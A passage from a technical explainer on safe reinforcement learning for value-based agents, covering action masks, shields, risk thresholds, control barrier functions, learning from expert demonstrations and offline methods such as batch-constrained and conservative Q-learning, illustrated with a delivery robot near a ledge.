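They also trained deep Q-networks to change lanes on a simulated motorway, using a fixed set of 500,000 recorded steps. They rewarded driving close to a desired speed. The rules forbade unsafe lane changes, required the car to keep right when there was a gap of at least ten seconds, and allowed at most two lane changes in ten seconds. The last rule needs a forecast, so the network also learned to predict the number of lane changes over the next five steps. The agent with the masked target was the only one to obey every rule at every step, and it drove close to the desired speed. The agent that applied the rules only when choosing actions never changed lanes in any of ten training runs. Across 50 settings of the penalty weights, agents trained with penalties either drove fast with many violations or slowly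 with few.

Masking the target improved speed and compliance with the other two rules. These results don't show that it prevents crashes, because the agents with penalties also used the rule against unsafe lane changes to mask their choices, and so had no safety violations.

### Shields that look ahead

A rule that covers only the next action can apply too late to prevent harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out that a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Their shield is a program that works out the safe actions in advance from a safety rule and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. The safety rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

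In one of their examples, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank on as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, half of this last requirement reads

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

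where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that.

The program treats the problem as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an opponent, which picks any event the abstraction allows. It finds the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to one of these states. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. The program derives both limits from the rule and the flow rates.

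At the ledge, what the shield forbids depends on the abstraction. If the abstraction assumes the floor is always dry, B is a safe state and the shield forbids only the sideways step. If it allows the robot to slip while moving forward, every action at B might end in a fall. B is then a losing state, so the shield forbids the short route at A, and the robot never falls. But the game ignores probabilities, so the shield would forbid this route even if the robot slipped only once in a million crossings.

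Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, which is a mask, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works with an agent that has already finished training, but during training the designer must decide which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the robot proposes a sideways step at B and the shield moves it forward, for a reward of 10. If the robot credits the 10 to "forward", its table is correct. If it credits the 10 to "sideways", the two actions end up with equal values, and without the shield the robot would step off the ledge about half the time. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the reward to be credited to the proposed action, provided the shield stays on permanently. They also allow the proposed action to be punished, but warn that unsafe actions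 may still be part of the final policy.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that a shielded agent never breaks the rule applies to any learner, however badly it has learned so far. It requires the following:

1. The abstraction includes everything that can happen in the real environment. It may also include things that never happen, at the price of a stricter shield.
2. The shield reads the facts it needs, such as the water level, correctly.
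3. From the starting state, there is some way to obey the rule forever, against every event in the abstraction.
4. The shield checks every action, after training as well as during it.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the rule as written, so harms the rule leaves out can still happen. For Q-learning to converge as usual, the agent must also observe the shield's internal state, such as how long ago the valve moved, unless the current observation already determines it.

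If the first assumption fails, the protection fails too. The shield has to work only in environments that match the model, so the construction counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the agent. After such an event, the shield permits every action. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly warns that a shielded agent that sees only part of its surroundings may break the rule if the model has the wrong structure.

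Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation, using only value-based agents. A deep Q-network that learned to drive around a block never crashed with the shield, while the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. In the game Seaquest, a shield that controlled when a submarine surfaced prevented every violation without changing the score. In the water tank, shielded Q-learning and Sarsa agents both found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. However, the two grid-world tests used exact models, which engineers rarely have for real machines.

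Recent work tries to learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range of possible dynamics and builds a shield that keeps the probability of obeying the rule above a set threshold for every dynamics in that range. The guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and the shield becomes less strict as the estimates improve. The shield restricts the probabilities with which an agent picks its actions, so a Q-learner that always takes its best action could not use it directly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning and keeps updating the shield as the agent collects data. This brings back some of the original problem, because someone has to try a forbidden action to find out that it is harmless.

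### Risk thresholds and states with no safe action

Where some risk is unavoidable, a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe may leave the agent with none. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates each action's risk, meaning the probability of breaking the rule within a fixed number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if δ times that action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.8 and risks of 10%, 12% and 30%, it allows the first two actions and blocks the third. It always allows the safest action, so the agent has at least one action available.

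But if one action has no risk, this rule blocks every action that has any, so the robot again can't use the ledge because of a one-in-a-million chance of slipping. The alternative is to allow any action whose risk is within a fixed limit λ, and to fall back on the safest action if none qualifies. A limit of 1% would let the robot use the ledge as long as it slips on less than one crossing in a hundred. Both versions assess risk only a limited number of steps ahead, so the agent can still reach a situation where every action is dangerous.

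Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, where the shield had to prevent collisions. The shield ran its calculations while the snake moved between crossings. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. A simple Q-learning agent trained with a 15-step shield never lost a game to a collision during training. With the shield still on, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one.

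A strict shield can lower rewards even when the risk estimates are right. In tests with deep Q-networks, a 1% limit gave slightly lower rewards during training than a 50% limit. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples that involved a slight risk, which gave its opponent time to finish first. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers a value-based learner that also plans with a model, criticises most shields for intervening only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. By then, the only safe actions left may be poor ones.

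### Simpler rules for deep Q-networks

Writing an abstraction takes effort, and several researchers have used plain if-then rules instead. In rule-interposing learning, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each rule has a condition and a set of acceptable actions. If a deep Q-network picks an action outside the set, the program rejects it with probability

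P = p₀ · γᵗ

and substitutes a random acceptable action. (Here γ is a decay rate, not the discount factor.) For rules meant to speed up learning, Zhang and colleagues used p₀ = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the probability of rejection is 11% at t = 10 and 1% at t = 20. For safety rules both numbers are 1, and the program rejects every violation.

With the fading rules, the agent reached a fixed level of reward in 20% less time in Flappy Bird, 8% less in a shooting game called Space War and 32% less in Breakout. The always-on rules were tested only in a grid world, where falling into a trap carried a penalty of 600. The rule forbade stepping into a neighbouring trap, and the agent never did so during training.

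Rules can also conflict, and if no action satisfies all the rules that apply, the program ignores all of them. Suppose one rule allows only "forward" at B and another forbids "forward" when a person is in the way. No action satisfies both, so the robot can step off the ledge or walk into the person. Kalweit and colleagues handled conflicts better by giving the safety rule priority and treating "stay in lane" as always safe. Rules can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues print a rule for Space War that moves the plane left when the nearest enemy is on its right, although the stated strategy is to move toward the enemy. This is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in a safety rule that is always on would override the correct action every time.

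In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) restricted the random actions in ε-greedy exploration to those the rules allow, which they called guided exploration. This version does not check actions the agent picks by Q-value. The robot could still step sideways on its first visit to B, when both estimates are zero and the agent breaks the tie at random. Their other version, full guidance, also checks actions picked by Q-value and replaces unsafe ones with a random safe action. If no action is safe, both versions allow any action.

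They tested both on a road-crossing game and four Atari games, using rules about nearby objects, such as not moving up when a car is directly above. Both reduced deaths and collisions during training in every game, and raised the best score as well:

| Game | Plain deep Q-network | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
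| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

The scores are less surprising than they look, because the researchers chose games in which staying alive is most of the task. The reduction in deaths was small in some games. Nikonova and colleagues put this down to rules that look only one step ahead, when a player in Ms. Pac-Man has to avoid getting trapped several moves earlier. (They also tried a learned classifier in place of hand-written rules, an approach covered in the section on blocking.)

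Zhang and colleagues left the maximum in the update target unmasked, as did Nikonova and colleagues. Their targets could therefore use the value of an action that the rules forbid, like the sideways step that the robot values at 12.

### What an agent learns from a refusal

Some machines have built-in limits that block dangerous commands. Ordinary Q-learning learns very little from a blocked command, as Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) explain in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. If the robot tries to step sideways at B and the controller blocks it, the robot stays where it is and receives no reward, so the update target is γ × 10. With γ = 0.99, a common setting in deep Q-networks, the forbidden action is worth 9.9 and the correct one 10. A network can easily rank two such close values in the wrong order, so the agent keeps trying the forbidden action.

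Seurin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, which applies when the value of a refused action a⁻ is too close to the values of the valid ones:

J = Q(s,a⁻) − min [Q(s,a) − m], with the minimum over the valid actions a

This pushes the refused action's value below that of the worst valid action by a margin m. They used m = 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a margin of 1 for the robot. The loss at B is then 9.9 − (10 − 1) = 0.9, so training lowers the value of the sideways step. The ordinary update pulls it back toward 9.9, so the learned value is a compromise between the two updates. Since the agent does not know in advance which actions are valid, a separate network learns to predict this from past refusals.

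In a maze where only 3 of 15 actions worked in each room, a plain deep Q-network reached the exit about 20% of the time. In a text game with 46 possible commands, it succeeded about half the time. With the extra loss, the agent received fewer refusals in both and came close to the best policy. The refused commands in these tests were useless, not dangerous, such as taking a sword that isn't there. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to stop asking, which matters for safety mainly if the controller might one day fail to refuse. (It can also be useful for an agent to ignore being overridden, as a later section explains.)

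The agent learns even less from a mask than from a refusal. Suppose the engineer switches off the mask of the robot whose Q-values started at 12, after a thousand runs without a sideways step. Q(B, sideways) is still 12 and Q(B, forward) is 10, so the robot steps off the ledge on its next visit to B. Masking the target does not prevent this, because it only stops the 12 from affecting the value of the short route.

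Könighofer and colleagues tried to solve this problem with what they called an informed shield. Whenever it blocks actions, it also sends the agent a reward of −100 for each of them, so the agent learns that they are bad without trying them. They trained deep Q-networks for Snake under four conditions, with a reward that encouraged risky attacks on the opponent, and then had each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it:

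| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

The penalties helped, but once the shield was off, the agent trained without one still did best, having learned about collisions by experiencing them. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shield made it harder for the network to learn what the danger was, because it penalised actions that might lead to a crash several moves later. They concluded that the shield has to stay on after training. With the 1% shield on, no agent lost through a collision.

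### Continuous actions

For actions that a mask cannot list one by one, such as steering angles, engineers can use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A filter then requires

h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

with ρ between 0 and 1, and changes the agent's action as little as possible to satisfy this. Suppose h is the robot's distance from a drop, in metres, and ρ = 0.8. At 1 metre, the robot may move at most 0.2 metres closer in one step, so the filter cuts a proposed step of 0.5 metres to 0.2. At 0.8 metres, the limit is 0.16. The robot can get close to the edge but never go over it, provided that the engineer's model of its movement is accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this step-by-step version suits reinforcement learning better than the older one for continuous time.

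In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used such filters to train simulated agents and a humanoid robot. Their learner, PPO, adjusts its policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function, so it is not value-based in the sense used here, but it had the same difficulty. In a navigation task with obstacles, agents trained with the filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter on, but in only 38.7% with it off. Agents trained without any protection succeeded in 51.4%.

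Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for proposing actions that the filter had to correct. Agents trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 92.7% of environments after the filter was removed. The penalty seems to account for most of this, since agents trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9%. The filter mainly made training safer, and it somewhat improved results when the simulated movements were noisy. The humanoid robot, trained with both, climbed stairs 0.3 metres high without a filter.

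Penalties alone leave the agent free to break the rules while it learns. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) expressed expert safety rules in formal logic but used them only to give extra reward when a predicted next state obeyed them. In simulated robot tasks, its learner, which was not value-based, satisfied 95% of the constraints, compared with 83% for the best alternatives tested, and collected about three-quarters of the reward of an unconstrained agent. A mask or shield with a correct model would have prevented the remaining 5% of violations.

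## Expert demonstrations inside the value function

Masks and shields require someone to write down a rule. An expert who can't state a rule can often still demonstrate how to do the task safely, and because Q-learning is off-policy, the agent can train on recordings of those demonstrations. Simply copying the recordings into the replay buffer does little for safety by itself, because they contain no examples of unsafe actions.

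### What a recording leaves out

Suppose the engineer drives the delivery robot along the long route ten times, and a network trains only on those recordings. The updates bring Q(A, long) to its correct value of 8.1. No recorded step takes the short route, so no update corrects Q(A, short), and the network's output for it is arbitrary. If that output is 8.5, the robot takes the short route toward the ledge on its first run, although all ten recordings avoid it.

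The error also spreads, because the update target for any step that ends in A uses the highest value at A, which is now the made-up 8.5. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) identified this in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* as the reason ordinary Q-learning on demonstrations fails. Demonstrations cover a narrow set of states and few of the possible actions, and the update uses the highest of the values that have no data behind them. An agent training only on recordings cannot try the overvalued action and correct the estimate, as an exploring agent eventually would.

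### The margin loss

Their method, DQfD, adds a term to the training loss that compares the expert's action a_E with all the others:

J_E = max [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E), with the maximum taken over all actions a

The margin l(a_E,a) is zero for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other action. At A, the expert's long route scores 8.1 and the short route scores 8.5 + 0.8 = 9.3, so the loss is 9.3 − 8.1 = 1.2. Training lowers Q(A, short) and raises Q(A, long) until Q(A, long) is higher by at least 0.8, which brings the loss to zero. Since the ordinary updates hold Q(A, long) near 8.1, Q(A, short) ends up at about 7.3 or below, and the robot takes the long route, as the engineer did.

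The margin loss alone would rank the actions without making the values consistent from one step to the next, so DQfD keeps the Q-learning loss as well. It also adds a ten-step version of that loss and a small penalty on large network weights. The network first trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. The agent then starts to act and trains on a mixture of its own steps and the expert's. It never deletes the demonstrations from the buffer, whereas the original DQN would have eventually dropped them. It samples steps with large prediction errors more often, with a bonus for demonstrated steps. Hester and colleagues also replaced reward clipping with a logarithmic scale, on which a penalty of 100 becomes about 4.6 and a penalty of 1 becomes about 0.7.

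Once the robot starts acting, its own experience can conflict with the margin. The short route is worth 9 under the engineer's reward, so each update on one of the robot's own crossings moves Q(A, short) toward 9, while each update on a demonstrated step at A lowers it. If we count only the one-step loss and the margin loss, and draw the two kinds of step equally often, the values settle at 8.6 for the long route and 8.5 for the short one. If training draws the robot's crossings twice as often as the demonstrated steps, the short route settles at 8.75 and the robot goes back to the ledge. The robot therefore keeps to the long route only while demonstrations make up enough of the training data.

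Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps of human play per game. Over the first million steps, DQfD beat the same kind of network without demonstrations on 41 games, and the other network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD set the best published scores at the time on 11 games. Pure imitation scored below the human player in every game. In a comparison on two games, two agents that only added demonstrations to the replay buffer did worse than DQfD, even though they used the same prioritised sampling and ten-step returns. DQfD also did much worse early in training without the margin loss.

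These are scores, not counts of harm, although Hester and colleagues had real machines in mind, where an agent has to perform well from its first action. One game suggests how far an agent can move away from its demonstrations. In Road Runner, agents usually find a way of scoring that differs greatly from human play. The best human demonstration scored 20,200 and DQfD reached about 50,200, so it probably found the same exploit. That is welcome in a video game, but on the ledge it would mean the short route. (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later paired DQfD with a reward learned from human judgments.)

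### Inferring the rule the expert followed

The engineer took a route worth 8.1 when one worth 9 was available, which would make sense if the engineer was obeying a rule that the reward leaves out. The margin loss doesn't use this clue. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward, it takes the reward as known and infers only the constraint, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

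*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there learns to use the lower bridge. An agent that sees the expert take the slower bridge can infer that something is wrong with the quicker one.

They assume that the expert follows a path τ with probability proportional to

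exp(β r(τ)) · ζ(τ)

where r(τ) is the path's discounted reward, β is how reliably the expert picks high rewards, and ζ(τ) is the product over all steps of a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). With β = 1 and no rule, an expert at A would take the long route about 29% of the time, so ten long runs in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 250,000. If a rule forbids B, the long route is the only one left, and the same ten runs have a probability of 1.

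A neural network learns ζ. The algorithm repeatedly trains an agent under the current estimate of ζ, then raises ζ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's. An extra term favours values near 1, so that the constraint forbids as little as possible. The agent in these experiments was PPO, which isn't value-based, but the learned constraint is separate from the agent, so a designer could give it to a Q-learner as a mask.

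That separation can make a learned constraint reusable on other robots. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and transferred it to two others, one with a different body and task and one with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level reward while respecting the constraint. For comparison, the researchers trained agents whose reward included the logarithm of an imitation-style discriminator's output. This method worked just as well on the original robot. After the transfer, its agents broke no constraints but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraints, because the discriminator had ruled out too much behavior.

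### SafeQIL: caution without an explicit rule

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) argues against judging the safety of whole paths. If a path's score is the product of its step scores, 100 steps that each score 0.99 give 0.37. One step near zero brings the whole score near zero, so the agent gets no credit for returning to safety after a mistake. A large reward can also outweigh a middling safety score. The paper's algorithm, SafeQIL, builds on SAC and makes the critic pessimistic about states that the expert did not visit, without inferring a constraint.

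A second network, the discriminator, takes a state s and outputs φ, a number near 1 if the state looks like the demonstrations and near 0 if it looks like the agent's own data. For each step the agent has taken, the critic then minimises

φ·(Q − [r + γQ′])² + (1 − φ)·(Q − [log φ + γQ′])² + (1 − φ)·(max(Q, cap) − cap)²

Here Q′ is the value of the next state. The first term is the usual update with the task reward, and it dominates in familiar states. The second term replaces the task reward with a penalty, log φ, which is −0.1 at φ = 0.9 and −2.3 at φ = 0.1. The third term is zero unless Q exceeds a cap. The cap is the update target at the nearest demonstrated state, which is the reward the expert received there plus the discounted value of the expert's next step. Another loss trains the critic on the demonstrations, which make up half of each batch.

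Suppose the engineer demonstrated only the long route and the discriminator gives B a φ of 0.1. If D is the nearest demonstrated cell, the cap is 10, since the expert moved from there to the goal. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the value of moving forward from B settles at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2.3) = −1.1. The short route is then worth about −1 at A, against 8.1 for the long one, so the robot stays off the ledge without a rule or a written penalty. The margin loss could not have done this at B itself, because it needs an expert action to compare with and the expert never visited B.

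The cap matters only when rewards are large. If crossing the ledge earned 30 and the discriminator were unsure (φ = 0.5), the first two terms alone would give a value of 14.7. The cap would lower this to 13.1, which would still make the short route worth 11.8. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that values in unfamiliar states stay below those of nearby demonstrated states if the safety judgment is a yes or no, but they concede that the guarantee no longer holds when the judgment is a probability.

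Nor is φ really a probability of safety. A discriminator trained on equal batches does best by giving each state its share of expert data, so a safe state that appears equally often in both sets scores 0.5. The search for the nearest state is crude as well. It compares states by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the numbers that describe a state. (The published formula picks the state with the *lowest* similarity, presumably a slip.)

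### What SafeQIL achieved

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, in which a robot has to reach goals, circle within boundaries, press buttons or push an object. A person controlled the robot by keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each task, none of which incurred any safety cost. Every method trained with three random seeds and then ran 40 test episodes. One rival was VICRL, the method that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which learns a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single one. Another, SAC-GAIL, imitates the expert and ignores the task reward. The table gives the average safety cost, with the task reward in brackets:

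| Task | Human | SAC, no safety | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 44.8 (7.2) |
| Circle | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.0 (11.9) |
| Button | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 98.2 (0.1) |
| Push | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with plain SAC, but its cost stayed well above the human's, which was zero. The human also earned more reward on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL clearly succeeded only on Circle, and VICRL did better there. SafeQIL's reward was negative on Button and Push, so it reduced harm largely by failing at the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros correctly credit it with avoiding VICRL's collapse on Button, but that is a modest achievement.

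SafeQIL had consistently lower costs than the method of Anwar and colleagues in both configurations tested, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than methods that infer constraints. The averages are also uncertain. On Button, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across the three seeds was 73, larger than the average.

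Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned each method's settings separately for each task to get a good balance of reward and cost. A designer who doesn't know the constraint can't measure the cost, so couldn't tune SafeQIL this way. The reported costs are also only for the finished agents and leave out training. SafeQIL does not block any action while it learns, and each agent took a million steps in the simulator.

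To find out which parts matter, they removed them one at a time on the Goal task:

| Version | Safety cost | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeQIL | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 5.3 ± 1.9 |
| No cap | 29.0 ± 14.0 | 4.3 ± 4.4 |
| Cap not based on similarity | 30.3 ± 19.1 | 3.7 ± 2.5 |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 45.0 ± 5.0 | 1.1 ± 0.9 |
| No training on demonstrated steps | 8.4 ± 3.8 | −3.7 ± 1.0 |

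Without the cap, the average cost was slightly lower, but the cost varied far more between seeds. The argument for the cap is therefore consistency, though three seeds are weak evidence for that. The penalty seems to matter more for lowering the cost, since removing it brought the cost most of the way back to plain SAC's 49.2.

Adding demonstrations mostly failed to help SafeQIL, although it should make more safe states familiar. On Push, the cost was 57 with 40 demonstrations, 58 with 80, 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. On Goal, 160 demonstrations doubled the reward at the same cost, but with 320 the cost rose to 44. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving style drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states came with different actions and conflicting caps.

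### Is unfamiliar the same as unsafe?

SafeQIL treats distance from the demonstrations as a sign of danger. (Conservative Q-learning, covered in the next section, is similarly pessimistic, but about actions missing from the data.) SafeQIL's approach works as long as the robot can stay on the demonstrated route. Suppose a locked door blocks the long route, and there is a safe four-step detour that the engineer never drove. The ledge and the detour are both unfamiliar. If φ is 0.1 in every cell of both, the penalty applies three times on the detour, which is worth about −4.3 at A, and once on the ledge, which is worth about −1. The robot takes the ledge, because a penalty for unfamiliarity favours the shortest way through unfamiliar ground.

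Methods that infer a constraint can make the same mistake. With β = 1 and only the ledge forbidden, an expert choosing between the long route and the detour would pick the long route ten times in a row with a probability of 2.5%. Forbidding the detour as well raises this to 100%, so the method infers that the safe detour is forbidden too, unless its preference for few constraints is strong enough. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe this as forbidding everything the expert didn't do instead of only what is unsafe. They recommend demonstrations of several tasks in the same surroundings. If the engineer also makes deliveries that use the detour but never the ledge, the demonstrations distinguish the two. Their sufficient condition for identifying the constraint exactly calls for as many distinct expert policies as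 there are state–action pairs, which is six even for the original four-cell robot.

Comparing rewards is another way to tell the two apart. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) marks behaviour as unsafe only if it would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, because the best possible expert would have taken a better path if it had been safe. At A, the ledge is worth 9, more than the expert's 8.1, so it is marked as unsafe. The detour is worth only 7.3, so its absence from the recordings doesn't show that it is unsafe. The program learns a model of the robot's movements from the demonstrations, makes small changes to the expert's actions inside the model, and keeps the changes that would have raised the reward as examples of unsafe behaviour. This doesn't require a real robot to break the rule,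 whereas the usual inverse constrained methods may break it while they explore.

On five simulated robots, this method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset. It used only the 50,000 expert steps, without the 200,000 possibly unsafe steps that the earlier method needed. The experiments did not include a comparison with SafeQIL.

The argument depends on the expert being close to optimal, which people often are not. In SafeQIL's Goal task, the human scored 11.4 and unconstrained SAC scored 27.5. Part of that gap must be caution and part may be clumsiness with a keyboard, but the recordings don't show which is which. If the human was merely slow, driving faster would wrongly count as unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) allows for experts who are suboptimal by a bounded amount, and shows how to find a region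 guaranteed to lie within the forbidden one. This avoids false alarms but leaves some real hazards unmarked.

Even a correctly inferred constraint may not suit another machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure states themselves. A safe expert avoids both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. A shield computes a similar set, and knowing it spares the agent from looking ahead. But the set depends on how the demonstrator's machine moves. If the engineer's robot needs 1 metre to stop, the inferred rule forbids driving at full speed within 1 metre of the drop. A heavier robot that needs 2 metres to stop could be driving at full speed 1.5 metres from the drop, obeying the rule, and still go over the edge.

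Better data would help with most of these problems. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the expert's start and goal positions so that each new demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraint, which is a more promising use of the expert's time than repeating the same trips. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) adds negative demonstrations, which show actions that make failure unavoidable, such as accelerating when it is too late to brake. With one recorded step off the ledge, the agent could immediately tell that step apart from the detour. Where no such recordings exist, the algorithm collects them through trial and error, so the agent again has to fail before it learns which actions lead to failure.

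## Learning from records of expert decisions, without live trials

A hospital can't let a program try out drug doses on patients to learn which ones are harmful, but it has records of what clinicians gave each patient and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, trains an agent entirely on records like these. Training harms no one, so the only safety concern is how the finished agent behaves. But neither the agent nor the people deciding whether to trust it can check its estimates by acting on them.

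### Why the maximum fails on fixed data

As the previous section explained, an agent trained only on recordings can't correct the made-up values that the maximum picks out. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this problem extrapolation error. It proves that a Q-learning table trained on fixed records converges to the correct values for a different world, in which every unrecorded action ends the run and gives its own starting Q-value as the reward. A sideways step that no driver took at B therefore keeps its starting value, as it did when a mask ruled it out.

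They also trained an actor-critic agent on a simulated hopping robot while a second agent learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did far worse in every trial. Another agent, trained on a million steps from an expert, soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

### Restricting the maximum to what experts did

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, uses the masked update from the section on masks and shields, but takes the mask from the records instead of a written rule. The update target becomes

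r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum taken only over actions a′ recorded in s′

If every driver took the long route, the robot takes it too.

If each action always has the same result and the records consist of complete runs, one example of each step is enough, and the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the people who made the records. When results vary, a few examples can mislead. Suppose the robot slides off the ledge on one crossing in five, so that the short route is worth 7.2 and the long one 8.1. There is a 33% chance that five recorded crossings include no fall. If they include none, the robot values the short route at 9 and takes it.

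Patients' conditions rarely repeat exactly, so a network has to estimate which actions an expert might have taken. In the version by Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a second network learns G(a|s), the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The agent may use an action only if

G(a|s) / max G(â|s) > τ

where the maximum is the probability of the expert's most likely action. With τ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it becomes imitation. Suppose 95% of drivers at A took the long route and 5% took the short one, a ratio of 0.053. With τ = 0.1, the robot can't use the ledge. With τ = 0.05 it can, and does. The test measures how common an action is, so a common mistake passes and a safe but unusual treatment fails.

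Batch-constrained Q-learning can improve on imperfect experts. It clearly outperformed a recorded agent that picked random actions 30% of the time, though simply copying the recorded actions did best on purely expert data. On Atari games, most of the other offline methods that Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested did worse than the partly trained network that had produced the data.

### Lowering the values of untested actions

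Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keeps every action available but makes the unrecorded ones look worse. For each recorded step, with action a_D, training minimises

α[log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_D)] + ½[Q(s,a_D) − target]²

Here α sets the degree of pessimism and is not the learning rate. The sum runs over all actions, and its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. Suppose all drivers took the long route, and the network outputs 8.1 for the long route and 8.5 for the short one. The first bracket is then 9.01 − 8.1 = 0.91. Training reduces it by lowering Q(A, short) and raising Q(A, long). The second term holds Q(A, long) near 8.1, but nothing holds up Q(A, short), so it keeps falling, ever more slowly. (The margin loss in DQfD stops once it reaches a fixed gap.)

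If 5% of the drivers used the ledge, their steps pull Q(A, short) back toward 9. The robot then takes the long route if α is above about 0.1 and the ledge if α is below that. As with τ, the engineer has to choose α without testing the result.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. This holds for the average over the actions the policy takes, so the estimate for a single action that is common in the data can still be too high. On many benchmarks, their agents earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. The bound applies to reward, though, and for a robot whose reward leaves out falls it gives no limit on falls. (Proxy value propagation, a method for learning from human takeovers, lowers values in a related way.)

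### The AI Clinician

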